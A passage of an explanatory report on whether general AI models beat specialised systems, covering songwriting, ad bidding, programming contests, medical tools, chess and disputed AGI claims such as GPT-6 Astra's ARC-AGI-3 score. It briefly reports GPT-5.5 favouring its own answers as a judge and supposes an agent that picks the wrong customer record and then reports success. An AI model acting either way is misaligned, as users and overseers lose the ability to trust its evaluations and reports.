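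| MFA writers | Which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers | Which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers | Which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The percentages for prompted models are calculated from the study's odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. For experts judging writing quality, the published ratio of 0.13 compares the odds of choosing the model's passage with the odds of choosing the human one. If p is the share of choices that went to the model's passage, then (p/(1 − p))² = 0.13, so p is about 27%.

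Fine-tuning reversed the experts' verdict. This may be partly because it removed habits such as clichés. An automatic detector flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The two conditions weren't perfectly matched, because the prompted condition used three models and 50 authors, while the fine-tuned condition used one model and 30 authors. Each fine-tuned model also supplied only one passage.

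A general audience preferred the prompted models' writing while experts clearly didn't, so a popular vote can't establish whether a model has a songwriter's craft. The study also suggests that a model that writes a mediocre lyric when prompted might write a better one after more training.

The paper doesn't show that craft carries over between fields. Each fine-tuned model learned from an author's prose and then imitated it, so the task was very close to the training. The songwriting equivalent would be to train a model on one songwriter's lyrics and ask it for new lyrics in the same style. The passages also didn't need a chorus, a hook or words that fit a beat.

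### An experiment that could show transfer

You can't tell from a good lyric where a general model learned to write it. Guo and colleagues collected the lyrics of 2.5 million songs from a single streaming service, and the web contains many more. Researchers assume that chatbots have learned some of them. *Beyond English* (2025) tests models by asking for the words of existing songs and counting the lines that don't belong. A chatbot that writes a chorus as short and memorable as a slogan may have learned to do this from slogans, but it could just as well have learned from other choruses.

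A test of transfer has to vary the training in another craft and keep the songs the same:

1. Train several copies of a model from scratch on the same general text, with all song lyrics removed.
2. Give one copy extra training on poetry, another on fiction and a third on advertising copy. A fourth gets the same amount of plain text, such as instruction manuals.
3. Train every copy on the same small set of songs, and test them after 0, 500 and 5,000 songs.
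4. Have each copy write lyrics for the same themes and melodies, and check the results for copied lines.
5. Have one singer record all the lyrics, and ask songwriters to compare them in pairs without knowing which copy wrote which.

If the copy trained on poetry beats the one trained on manuals, craft has transferred from poetry to songwriting. Transfer might also show up as the poetry-trained copy reaching the same standard after fewer songs. The judges should score each part of the lyric separately, because poetry ought to help most with rhyme and stress, fiction with the story, and advertising with the hook. If all three raised every score equally, they might only have made the models more fluent.

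Using one singer prevents differences in voice from deciding the result. Similarly, the *BARS* researchers had to exclude clips with many wrong or missing words because those errors overshadowed everything else. AI judges would be cheaper than songwriters but might miss faults of form. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars gave Gemma's poems an average of 1.72 for keeping to the metre and Qwen's 4.46, although AI judges had rated the two models almost equally overall.

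Judges shouldn't know that a model wrote the lyrics. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), people liked music less when it was labelled as AI-generated than when it was labelled as coming from a soundtrack (2.87 against 3.15), although the AI label made no difference compared with no label.

With the usual standards of proof, the number of independent comparisons needed is about

n = (0.98 + 0.84√(p(1 − p)))² / (p − 0.5)²,

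where p is the share that the better copy wins. That is about 200 comparisons if it wins 60% of the time and about 780 if it wins 55%. Each comparison needs a new pair of lyrics, because ten opinions on one pair say little about the next. The researchers should also train each copy more than once.

Removing the songs would be the hardest step. Hymns, ballads and nursery rhymes are both poems and songs, and novels quote lyrics. A strict filter would also remove the poetry most like songwriting, which could hide real transfer, while a loose one would leave some songs in.

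A version that needs less compute would start with an existing model, which has already learned from many songs, and give its copies the extra training in step 2. The copies would then start with equal knowledge of songs rather than none. A gain would show that more poetry improves lyrics. No gain would be harder to interpret, because poetry might already have helped during the model's original training.

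Nobody appears to have published either version. The method in *SongSage* is close, but the extra training was on songs themselves. Someone could run the cheaper version with Ding and colleagues' design by splitting its creative-writing domain into poetry, fiction, advertising copy and lyrics, and replacing the AI grader with songwriters.

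## When does a specialised system still beat a general model?

In the lyric comparison, SongSage beat much broader models because its developers had trained it on songs. The case for a specialised system is strongest when the objective is fixed, feedback is abundant, and the system must make a great many decisions, each within milliseconds and at almost no cost.

Advertising auctions meet all five. The advertiser chooses the measure, every auction returns a result and often a price, and the auction ends before the page has loaded. A large campaign may enter millions of auctions, many of them for impressions worth a few cents. In the Pixie comparison, the single agent needed about three minutes and $0.09 to recommend actions for one campaign. At that rate, a million auctions would cost $90,000. If models became a thousand times cheaper, many advertisers could afford the resulting $90, but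 three minutes would still be far too slow, whereas a bidder that only divides a predicted value by one number can respond in time.

The deadline is therefore harder to overcome than the cost. A fixed objective and abundant feedback are weaker reasons to specialise, because a developer can use the same feedback to train a general model.

### Planning a day's budget

Dividing a budget between parts of the day is a slower decision than bidding, so a language model has time to make it. *DARA* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested this for advertisers with only a few past days of data. As in the earlier split between search and social media, the last dollar spent in each period should bring the same return. *DARA* measures how far a plan is from this ideal by the variance of those returns across periods.

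Of the four designs compared, a single language model that planned the budget directly had the highest variance. Training it with reinforcement learning helped slightly. Dividing the job between two models helped much more, even without extra training, and two trained models did best. In this last design, called DARA, one model proposes a budget split based on past records, and the other adjusts it in later rounds as new returns come in.

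DARA did 10.6% to 12.2% better than the strongest baseline, a simplified version of an existing reinforcement-learning planner. If these percentages refer to the variance, an 11% improvement means 11% less value lost to a bad split, not 11% more sales. This holds for return curves that bend equally, because the loss is then proportional to the variance. Song and colleagues, several of whom work at Alibaba, ran the tests in simulations, not live campaigns. One simulation was built from a shopping platform's advertising data.

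People also worked out much of the strategy beforehand. They split the task in two and wrote prompts instructing the models to equalise returns by moving money from the weakest periods to the strongest. DARA is better described as a specialised system made from general parts, and it still leaves individual bids to other software.

### A general model overtakes a specialist

Competitive programming also has a fixed objective and plenty of feedback, since a program either passes the tests or fails them. But contestants have hours rather than milliseconds to answer. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares a system built for one contest with a later general model.

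The contest was the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), where school students have ten hours for six problems and may submit up to 50 programs for each. OpenAI took its general reasoning model o1, trained it further on programming and added a strategy designed by people. The resulting system, o1-ioi, worked as follows:

1. It divided each problem into the subtasks that the judges score separately, and generated 10,000 programs for each.
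2. It ran the programs on 256 test inputs written with the model's help, and grouped programs that gave identical outputs.
3. It ranked the groups using a learned quality score and penalties for failed tests. OpenAI had tuned the penalties on earlier contests.
4. It submitted the best programs in turn, starting with the hardest subtasks.

OpenAI dropped nearly all of this for o3, the later model. The model received each problem whole and made 1,024 attempts at it, and OpenAI submitted the 50 that used the most computing.

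| System | How OpenAI chose the programs | Submissions allowed per problem | Score out of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-ioi | At random | 50 | 156 |
| o1-ioi | Hand-made strategy | 50 | 213 |
| o1-ioi | No selection | 10,000 | 362.14 |
| o3 | Most computing used | 50 | 395.64 |

With 10,000 submissions, o1-ioi just reached the gold medal threshold of about 360 points. It could therefore write good enough programs, but the hand-made strategy often failed to find them. On some problems, o3 checked its own work by writing a slow, simple program as well as a fast one and comparing their answers, although nobody had scripted that step.

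On CodeForces, a programming contest website, the general o1 had a rating of 1673. Further training on programming raised it to 1807, rejecting programs that failed the public tests raised it to 2092, and using the full strategy raised it to 2214. The simple filter based on public tests accounted for more than half of the total gain. But o3 reached 2724 without any of these additions.

The results show that specialisation made o1 much stronger, and that the next general model, o3, was stronger again. They don't prove that generality itself made the difference, because OpenAI trained o3 with far more compute than o1, and o3 also had fresher data for the IOI test. Nobody tried the hand-made strategy on o3, which might have done better still with it. A company that pays for a specialised system can expect its lead to be temporary. The strategy also relied on the contest's rules, which provide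 subtasks and public tests that most software projects lack.

### Two verdicts on medical tools

Clinical questions have a less definite objective, because an answer should be correct, useful at the bedside and easy to check. OpenEvidence, a popular tool for physicians, answers these questions from the medical literature. It is built on a language model, so it is much closer to a general chatbot than an automatic bidder is.

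Two June 2026 comparisons of general and specialised systems reached opposite conclusions. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a *Nature Medicine* study by Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, which found that general models did better. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenEvidence, a specialised tool, did better.

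| | Oermann and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Specialised tools | OpenEvidence, UpToDate Expert AI | OpenEvidence |
| Real questions | 100, from a hospital's ChatGPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence |
| Physicians | 12 | 149, matched to questions by speciality |
| Method | Score each answer separately | Choose between two answers |

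Feng and colleagues score each system by its wins minus its losses, as a share of its comparisons. On accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 percentage points, Claude −1.5, Gemini −2.1 and GPT-5.5 −21.1. Brevity may have hurt GPT-5.5, whose answer was the shorter one in 83% of its comparisons.

The two studies may disagree partly because each kind of system did better on questions from its own users. Physicians may take quick factual questions to OpenEvidence and other work to ChatGPT. But the studies also disagreed on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, so the source of the questions can't be the only reason. According to eMarketer's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, OpenEvidence scored 62.6% on realistic health conversations in the NYU team's study, while the general models scored 77.0% to 88.0%. On the HealthBench questions in the other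 study, OpenEvidence led on accuracy with +14.1 points.

The NYU team used a panel of three AI models to grade the benchmark answers, which may have biased the scores. When Feng and colleagues asked three general models to repeat the physicians' comparisons, GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers. But the AI judges generally agreed with the physicians that OpenEvidence was best, so AI grading alone probably doesn't explain the difference between the two studies' results. The studies also used different system versions and scoring methods, and neither can separate the effects of these differences.

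Both studies have drawn questions about commercial interests. OpenEvidence supplied the questions for the favourable study, emailed 12,000 physicians and paid participants, 149 of whom finished. Its authors have no affiliation with the company. They planned the analysis in advance and ran it without knowing which system was which. OpenEvidence has demanded that *Nature Medicine* retract the unfavourable study, claiming that its authors wanted access to the company's software for a rival product. Oermann stands by the results and the disclosures.

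Other comparisons are just as mixed. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* reports that blinded raters at several centres preferred ChatGPT-5 Thinking to both OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, a certified medical device in the EU. Specialised systems had done better two years earlier in *Answering real-world clinical questions using large language model based systems* (2024), where general models gave relevant, evidence-based answers to only 2–10% of questions, compared with 24% for OpenEvidence and 58% for ChatRWD, which runs new comparative studies on request. However, the reviewers in that study knew which system had written each answer.

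Models with extra medical training follow the same pattern as o1-ioi. *Medmarks* (2026) found that they mostly beat the general models they started from. But a newer general model, Qwen3 30B-A3B, scored slightly higher than one of the medical models on one set of tests (0.559 against 0.552), though it scored lower on open-ended questions (0.413 against 0.476).

A physician can use both kinds of system. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical education centre, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence to look up a drug dose and a general model for a second opinion on a tricky case. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher, sees too little evidence that any of these systems improves patients' health.

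### Chess still belongs to the engines

According to Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, dedicated chess programs such as Stockfish would beat every leading general model "without a doubt". Google made this prediction when it launched Game Arena, a site where general models play games against each other.

Published results suggest that specialised systems still beat general models at chess. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), the best general model, OpenAI's o3 at a low reasoning setting, reached an Elo rating of about 758, only slightly above an average player. *ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 language models, and none beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur. *Game Arena* (2026) rates Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 1325, but on a separate scale based on games between language models. These models date from February 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap.

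A language model can play chess very well if it trains for it. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) describes a Llama model trained on chess, with an estimated rating of 2630, which is grandmaster level. On the Elo scale, a player rated D points below an opponent can expect a score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)).

Two language models can differ enormously at chess because one has specialised in it. The 1,872-point gap between the specialised model and o3 would imply that o3 scores about one point in 48,000 games, but the two ratings come from different tests, so the exact number means little. The same source cites an estimate of about 1750 for the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, which suggests that a general model's rating depends heavily on how testers present the game.

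A general model caught up in programming contests but not in chess, although both have clear goals and almost unlimited feedback. This is partly because developers have much more reason to train their models to program than to play chess. It is also because a chess engine can examine millions of positions before it moves, while a language model has to write out its reasoning piece by piece. Choosing a single chess move therefore involves the same conditions that rule out a language model in an advertising auction.

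### Many services or one agent?

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that AI could become general without any single general agent. In his account, companies develop a growing number of services, each with a limited task, including one that develops new services. Together they could do whatever a general agent could, while people decide how to combine them.

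Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, had argued against relying on such tools three years earlier, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. A tool only gives advice, so a person has to read it and act, which is slow and expensive, while an agent can act at the right moment. Branwen also expects agents to become more capable, because they can learn which data to collect, which calculations to run and when to stop. Competition would therefore push people to turn their tools into agents.

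The programming contest supports Branwen's argument. OpenAI's engineers decided which tests o1-ioi would run, whereas o3 learned to make some of those decisions itself and did better. Advertising supports the point about speed, because no person could approve each bid. But an automatic bidder already acts alone and is still narrow, and a chess engine chooses which positions to examine but can only play chess. Branwen gives good reasons to let a system act and direct its own computing, but not to make it general.

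Drexler's case looks strongest where a task divides cleanly. DARA improved when people split one model's job in two, and Rodman uses two medical tools well by knowing which to use when. In the hiking-app launch, however, the valuable step was noticing that a search report mattered to a welcome email. A collection of services needs something to notice such connections. Drexler could answer that coordination is one more service, but a service that can coordinate any combination of the others would be hard to distinguish from a general agent.

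### Should generality be a goal at all?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and colleagues (2026) reject general intelligence as a goal for AI. They argue that people only seem general because we don't notice the tasks we are bad at. Magnus Carlsen, for example, is a great chess player by human standards but plays poorly compared with a computer. The researchers propose aiming instead for systems that can learn to outperform people at any human task, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure progress by how quickly a system learns.

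They give several reasons to expect specialists to win:

- The "no free lunch" theorem proves that no learning method is best for every possible problem.
- With limited energy and computing, a system that spreads its effort over more tasks has less for each.
- Training on one task can damage performance on another. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, did so well because its designers aimed everything at that problem.
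- Some large models send each input to only a few of their internal parts, so even a model that looks general may be specialised inside.

The theorem is the weakest of these, because it averages over all possible problems, most of which are meaningless noise. The tasks people care about have a lot in common. For example, training on the number game Countdown improved one model's science score. The theorem would also count against a system that can learn anything useful, which is what Goldfeder and colleagues want to build.

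The argument from limited computing is better. It explains why extra training on programming helped o1 and why a Llama model trained on chess plays so much better than o3. But it assumes that the specialised and general models have the same budget. Developers can spend far more on a general model because they can sell it for thousands of uses, and a larger training budget helped o3 beat o1-ioi. Training on other tasks can also harm a skill, as the experiments on the order of training showed.

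Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, objects that the argument rests on confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He argues that a brain is general because it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has enough, so in practice people can handle only a tiny share of possible problems. Much of this dispute is about what "general intelligence" means, and they acknowledge that their own goal is close to what Chollet calls by that name. The practical disagreement is about whether to use one model or several specialised systems, with engineers designing how they fit together.

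### Where is the generality in a hybrid?

Many systems avoid the choice by having a general model set the goals and narrow optimisers carry them out. Suppose a shop earns $30 on a jacket, customers return 20% of the jackets, and each return costs the shop $5 instead of earning anything. An average sale is then worth

0.8 × $30 − 0.2 × $5 = $23.

If an experiment shows that only half of the credited sales are incremental, the shop breaks even at $11.50 of advertising per credited sale. An agent can collect these facts from the accounts, the returns system and the experiment report, then give the bidding tool a target below $11.50. The tool uses this target in every auction until the agent revises it, perhaps the next day. Each review by the general model costs only $0.09, even if the tool enters a million auctions before the next one.

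Chess programs can divide the work in a similar way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites research in which a language model combined with a search program reached grandmaster level while examining far fewer positions than engines usually do. It also cites work in which a separate solver made language models more accurate at spatial problems.

When a general model uses a specialised tool, you can find out where the system's abilities come from by replacing one part at a time. A chatbot that calls Stockfish for every move plays superb chess. Without Stockfish, it plays like an amateur. If a ten-line script replaces the chatbot and calls Stockfish instead, it plays just as well as the chatbot did. The chess skill therefore comes from Stockfish, while the chatbot contributes other things, such as explaining a move to a beginner or noticing that the user would rather stop playing.

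The harness can matter as much as the tools. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* describes Medprompt, a method that selects relevant examples for each medical question, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines several answers generated with the options in shuffled order. With Medprompt and no retraining, a general model matched or beat specially trained medical models on standard tests. A harness can also be used to make a model narrower. Rao, in *Commodity Intelligence*, built a chatbot from his own older writing and found that the underlying Claude model kept discussing subjects he knows nothing and cares nothing about. To make it sound like him, he had to add filters based on what he doesn't know.

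Rao concludes that calling language models general means that they hold widely shared knowledge, not that they can do everything. He adds that knowledge that has settled into fixed procedures usually ends up in the tools an agent calls, which fits the bidding tool well. But procedures can also move from software into the model, as when o3 learned a kind of checking that engineers had built into the software around o1-ioi.

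A tester could measure how much the model, the harness and the tools each contribute by testing all eight combinations of two models, two harnesses and two sets of tools on the same unfamiliar jobs. If a weaker model does nearly as well in the same harness, the people who wrote the harness have done most of the general thinking. MerchantBench came close to this design, and in its simulated shop the choice of model mattered more than the choice of harness.

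## Where do claims of general intelligence outrun the evidence?

A claim of general intelligence can mislead even when every figure behind it is correct. A company may name a product after an ability the product lacks, describe planned work as finished, credit a model with what the software around it contributed, or publish an average that hides a serious weakness. Sceptics make similar mistakes that understate what a system can do.

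### A name in place of an ability

In the 2010s, Adgorithms sold Albert, which it described as the first fully autonomous AI marketing platform. According to Rijo, the company joined London's AIM stock market in 2015, later renamed itself Albert Technologies, and came under Zoomd's ownership in March 2022. The listing shows that investors liked the idea, but it isn't evidence of what the product could do.

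"Fully autonomous" describes how little a person has to do, not how many kinds of work a system can do. An automatic bidder, for example, is fully autonomous within an auction but does only one kind of work. To judge Albert, a buyer would have needed to know which decisions it made, which it left to the client's staff, and whether its campaigns produced more incremental sales than campaigns run by people.

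*What Is Advertising General Intelligence?* (2025), published by the advertising software company Madgicx, uses "AGI" to mean a system that would reason about all advertising work like an experienced marketer. The company admits that no such system exists yet and classes its own tools for launching advertisements as narrow AI. It also calls its AI Marketer product a "bridge" to AGI and offers readers a free trial. It expects early versions of AGI by 2026, citing unnamed "industry experts".

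To illustrate how AGI would differ from current tools, Madgicx imagines a group of advertisements whose cost per sale has risen. A current tool would recommend cutting the budget by 20%. An AGI would explain that the audience is saturated and that competitors have launched campaigns, then suggest new audiences and messages. But a chatbot could already write that explanation in 2025. Finding out whether it is true is difficult, because it takes data about the competitors and probably an experiment.

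Over The Top SEO's *AGI and Marketing* similarly promises that one system will replace the separate tools for writing copy, analysing search rankings, grouping customers, designing advertisements and reporting results. The agency supports this claim with a definition of AGI but no test. It also understates what current AI tools can do, describing them as unable to carry knowledge from one context to another. In the transfer experiments, training on code alone raised a model's mathematics score by 16 points.

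### A plan in place of a result

In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta aimed to let companies fully automate their advertisements by the end of 2026. A company would supply a product picture and a budget, and Meta's software would produce the images, video and text and select the audience.

Parts of this already exist. In the same month as the report, Meta introduced tools that generate text and images in a company's own colours, fonts and style. Advantage+ automates much of the rest, but Rijo's September 2026 list of what advertisers have to supply still includes more than a picture and a budget.

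One could test the plan by giving Meta's system only a product picture and a budget, then recording everything a person still has to do, such as correcting a false statement about the product or rejecting an image that shows the wrong colour. A second test would compare the extra sales that its ads cause with those from a campaign that people designed, because a system that needs no help can still advertise to people who were already about to buy.

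Even if it succeeded completely, the system wouldn't be general. It would use general models to generate text and images, but like Advantage+ today, it would work only on Meta's own platforms and optimise a measure the advertiser had picked.

### One model with two scores

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reports in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing with those words. The most widely quoted figure in support of the claim was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the third version of Chollet's benchmark.

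ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles of earlier versions with simple turn-based games that have no stated rules or goal. A player has to try actions, work out their effects, guess the goal and plan a route to it. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, first tested about 500 members of the public. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished.

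The score depends on how efficiently a player uses actions compared with this baseline, not just on how many games they solve. People can solve all the games, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score about 48% on the public ones.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model in two harnesses. In the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its private reasoning between moves and condensed the older parts of long games. For example, if Astra works out on its fifth move that a red switch opens a distant door but doesn't write this down, it may have to work it out again on the sixth move in the Standard harness.

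| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

Astra did almost equally well at every level of reasoning effort with the adapter, but its performance varied greatly with effort when the adapter was removed. Oddly, it then did better with no extra reasoning than with a little. The adapter also made the test cheaper, presumably because Astra didn't have to keep rediscovering the rules.

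The adapter only gives Astra access to its own earlier thoughts. It contains no knowledge of the games, unlike a harness with a chess engine inside, so the harness did not solve them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same kind of change raised the score of its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. Sol had similar help with memory and still scored far below Astra, so much of Astra's lead must come from the model. The comparison is rough because Astra's 99.9% comes from a different, semi-private set of games.

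Still, Astra isn't the only model that can get through the games with a suitable harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness from Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

Both Astra scores are useful. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* mistakenly compares a score from one with a score from the other, putting Astra's 99.9% with the adapter next to Sol's 7.8% in the Standard harness. A footnote states that Astra had two changed settings but doesn't mention that Sol lacked them. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which makes the rise over Sol eightfold instead of nearly thirteenfold. TNW acknowledges that its launch coverage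 repeated the mismatched figures.

Press accounts also differed on who can use the adapter. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes it as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW notes that it relies on documented features any developer can call. Both can be true, because anyone who builds on OpenAI's models can switch these features on, but a rival can't run its own model through them.

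### From a game score to an era

None of this settles whether Astra is AGI. ARC Prize called the model a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and clear endings that the real world lacks. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet".

OpenAI's charter reserves the term AGI for highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. Success at unfamiliar games is relevant because many jobs require learning unfamiliar things, but it doesn't measure the work itself. OpenAI's launch table did include an office-task benchmark, AutomationBench, on which Astra completed 41.4% of tasks and Sol 18.1%. By December, the best models had passed 60% in several business functions. These scores show rapid progress, but the benchmark has no human score to compare them with.

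Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials for Astra left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks from 44 occupations. The omission doesn't show that Astra did badly, but it means OpenAI announced an AGI era without publishing the result closest to its own definition of the term.

Brockman's other remarks were more cautious than his closing line. Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a report in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He thought it "not unreasonable to feel" that the AGI era had begun. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* reports that OpenAI made no formal claim in the launch materials to have reached AGI. No test could refute the feeling Brockman described, though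 someone could, with enough effort, check whether a system meets the charter's definition.

The improvement was also uneven. It was large on ARC-AGI-3 but very small on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. OpenAI's own table lists Astra at 61.2 and Sol at 60.9 on that index.

The figures a company publishes at launch can also change within hours. TNW, citing *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI altered five metrics after publication. For example, Astra's rate of false statements on one internal test went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Some of the changes favoured competitors. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told *Fortune* that scores often shift in the last hours before a launch, and suggested that companies explain each revision.

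### What an average can hide

Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors tried to replace such vague claims with a number. *A Definition of AGI* defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, gives each a weight of 10%, and adds up the points. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. As a percentage of the full marks for each ability, GPT-5 did as follows:

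| Ability | GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| Reading and writing | 100% |
| Mathematics | 100% |
| General knowledge | 90% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 70% |
| Hearing and speech | 60% |
| Working memory | 40% |
| Retrieving stored knowledge | 40% |
| Vision | 40% |
| Speed | 30% |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0% |

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* credits this approach with fixing the list of abilities in advance, which stops a developer from choosing only those its model is good at. But a total score can still hide a zero on one ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that can't retain anything new between sessions should be called generally intelligent, however many points it gets for speed.

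The answer depends partly on how one averages. Suppose an agent in an online shop has four abilities: understanding requests, finding the right records, writing to customers and checking its own work. It succeeds at the first three 90% of the time and at the last only 10% of the time. Three common averages give very different results:

- The arithmetic mean is (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1) / 4 = 0.70.
- The geometric mean is (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.52.
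- The harmonic mean is 4 / (1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.9 + 1/0.1) = 0.30.

Choosing a mean to combine ability scores is a judgement about how far strengths compensate for weaknesses. With the arithmetic mean, a gain of 0.1 in writing offsets a loss of 0.1 in checking. With the geometric mean, if one score halves, another has to double to compensate. The harmonic mean gives even more weight to the weakest ability.

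Facts about the job can inform that judgement. If each job needs only one of the four abilities, and all four come up equally often, the agent succeeds 70% of the time, the arithmetic mean of its scores. If every job needs all four and the errors are independent, it succeeds only 7% of the time. An agent scoring 0.52, the geometric mean, in every ability would do equally well. The harmonic mean would be right if the numbers were speeds and each job contained equal amounts of the four kinds of work, because the slowest part would take most of the time. If a person checks the agent's work, its weakness at checking matters much less, and the arithmetic mean of the other three scores may be the best guide.

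Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, puts these averages into one formula:

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

The s values are the scores for n abilities. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1, the harmonic mean when p is −1, and the geometric mean in the limit as p approaches 0. Fourati averages M(p) over all values of p from −1 to 1, so that a system needs balanced abilities to score well. GPT-5 scores 58% on the arithmetic mean (one point more than in the original), 16% on the geometric mean, 0% on the harmonic mean and 24% on the combined measure.

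The exact values of the 16% and the combined 24% are partly arbitrary. One ability scores zero, which would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other nine scores are, so Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny number. Both figures use a floor of one millionth, where 1 means human level. A floor of one thousandth would raise the 16% to about 31%, and one billionth would lower it to about 8%.

Fourati also considers a model like GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing memories instead of zero. The arithmetic mean would rise by three points, while the geometric mean, calculated with the same formula, would rise from 16% to about 55%. Because the improvement looks so different depending on the average used, it is better to publish all ten scores. Fourati likewise concludes that no single number can capture general intelligence.

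Each of the ten scores is itself an average, which can hide serious weaknesses. GPT-5's 60% for hearing and speech combines full marks for recognising speech with zero for rhythm and musical judgement, which a songwriting assistant needs to fit words to a tune. Planning contributes only 1% of the total, though it matters greatly to an agent that works across several applications. Hendrycks and his co-authors say they aim to measure the abilities of an educated person, and they warn that their score doesn't directly predict which jobs AI could automate.

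### The argument that general intelligence is already here

In a February 2026 commentary in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks of the University of California San Diego argued that there is already enough evidence to conclude that current language models have human-level general intelligence.

Those who call AI models generally intelligent argue that critics demand more of machines than of people. We readily call people generally intelligent, though they make mistakes and none is an expert in everything. We judge this from what they say and do across many situations, since we can't look inside their minds. By the same standard, the argument goes, a model should qualify if it converses like a person, solves olympiad mathematics and helps with research in several fields, even if it has no body, no goals of its own and no humanlike way of learning.

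This is a strong argument if "general" means breadth. It is also a fair answer to anyone who treats one silly mistake as proof that a model has no intelligence.

Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 weaken the common objection that models reproduce patterns from an immense amount of human text, so their good answers aren't evidence of general ability. That objection, which resembles Chollet's point that unlimited training data can produce skill without intelligence, was more convincing in February. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra had to learn unfamiliar games from a small number of actions, and with the adapter it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Someone could still object that the games share a format and that Astra may have practised on similar ones, but repetition of training data no longer describes the results well.

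Memory is the basis for a stronger objection to claims of general intelligence. A person who learns on Monday how a shop handles returns usually still knows it on Friday, whereas a model can use that information on Friday only if the harness has stored a note and supplies it again. People learn permanently from work in a way that a fixed model doesn't, although defenders can answer that people also rely on notebooks.

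The dispute has little bearing on whether to give a model a job. Even if the four researchers are right about intelligence, a shop owner still needs to know how often the model picks the wrong customer record and then reports success.

### When sceptics claim too much

People have often stopped counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine could do it, a habit known as the AI effect. The computer scientist Larry Tesler is said to have joked that AI is "whatever hasn't been done yet". Before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, many people thought that playing chess at the highest level required real intelligence. Afterwards, critics described Deep Blue's play as brute-force calculation.

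It can be fair to change one's mind about a test. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do much else, so chess turned out to be a worse test of general intelligence than people had believed. The fair way to revise a standard is to explain what the old test failed to measure and state the new standard before the next system tries it. Otherwise, a sceptic can reject every result without risking being wrong. ARC Prize did part of this when it announced at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI.

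ARC Prize's researchers wrongly predicted that even an AI that solved the games would need far more actions than people do. Astra at maximum effort used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, on average. The foundation published its failed prediction alongside the result, which makes its remaining doubts easier to trust.

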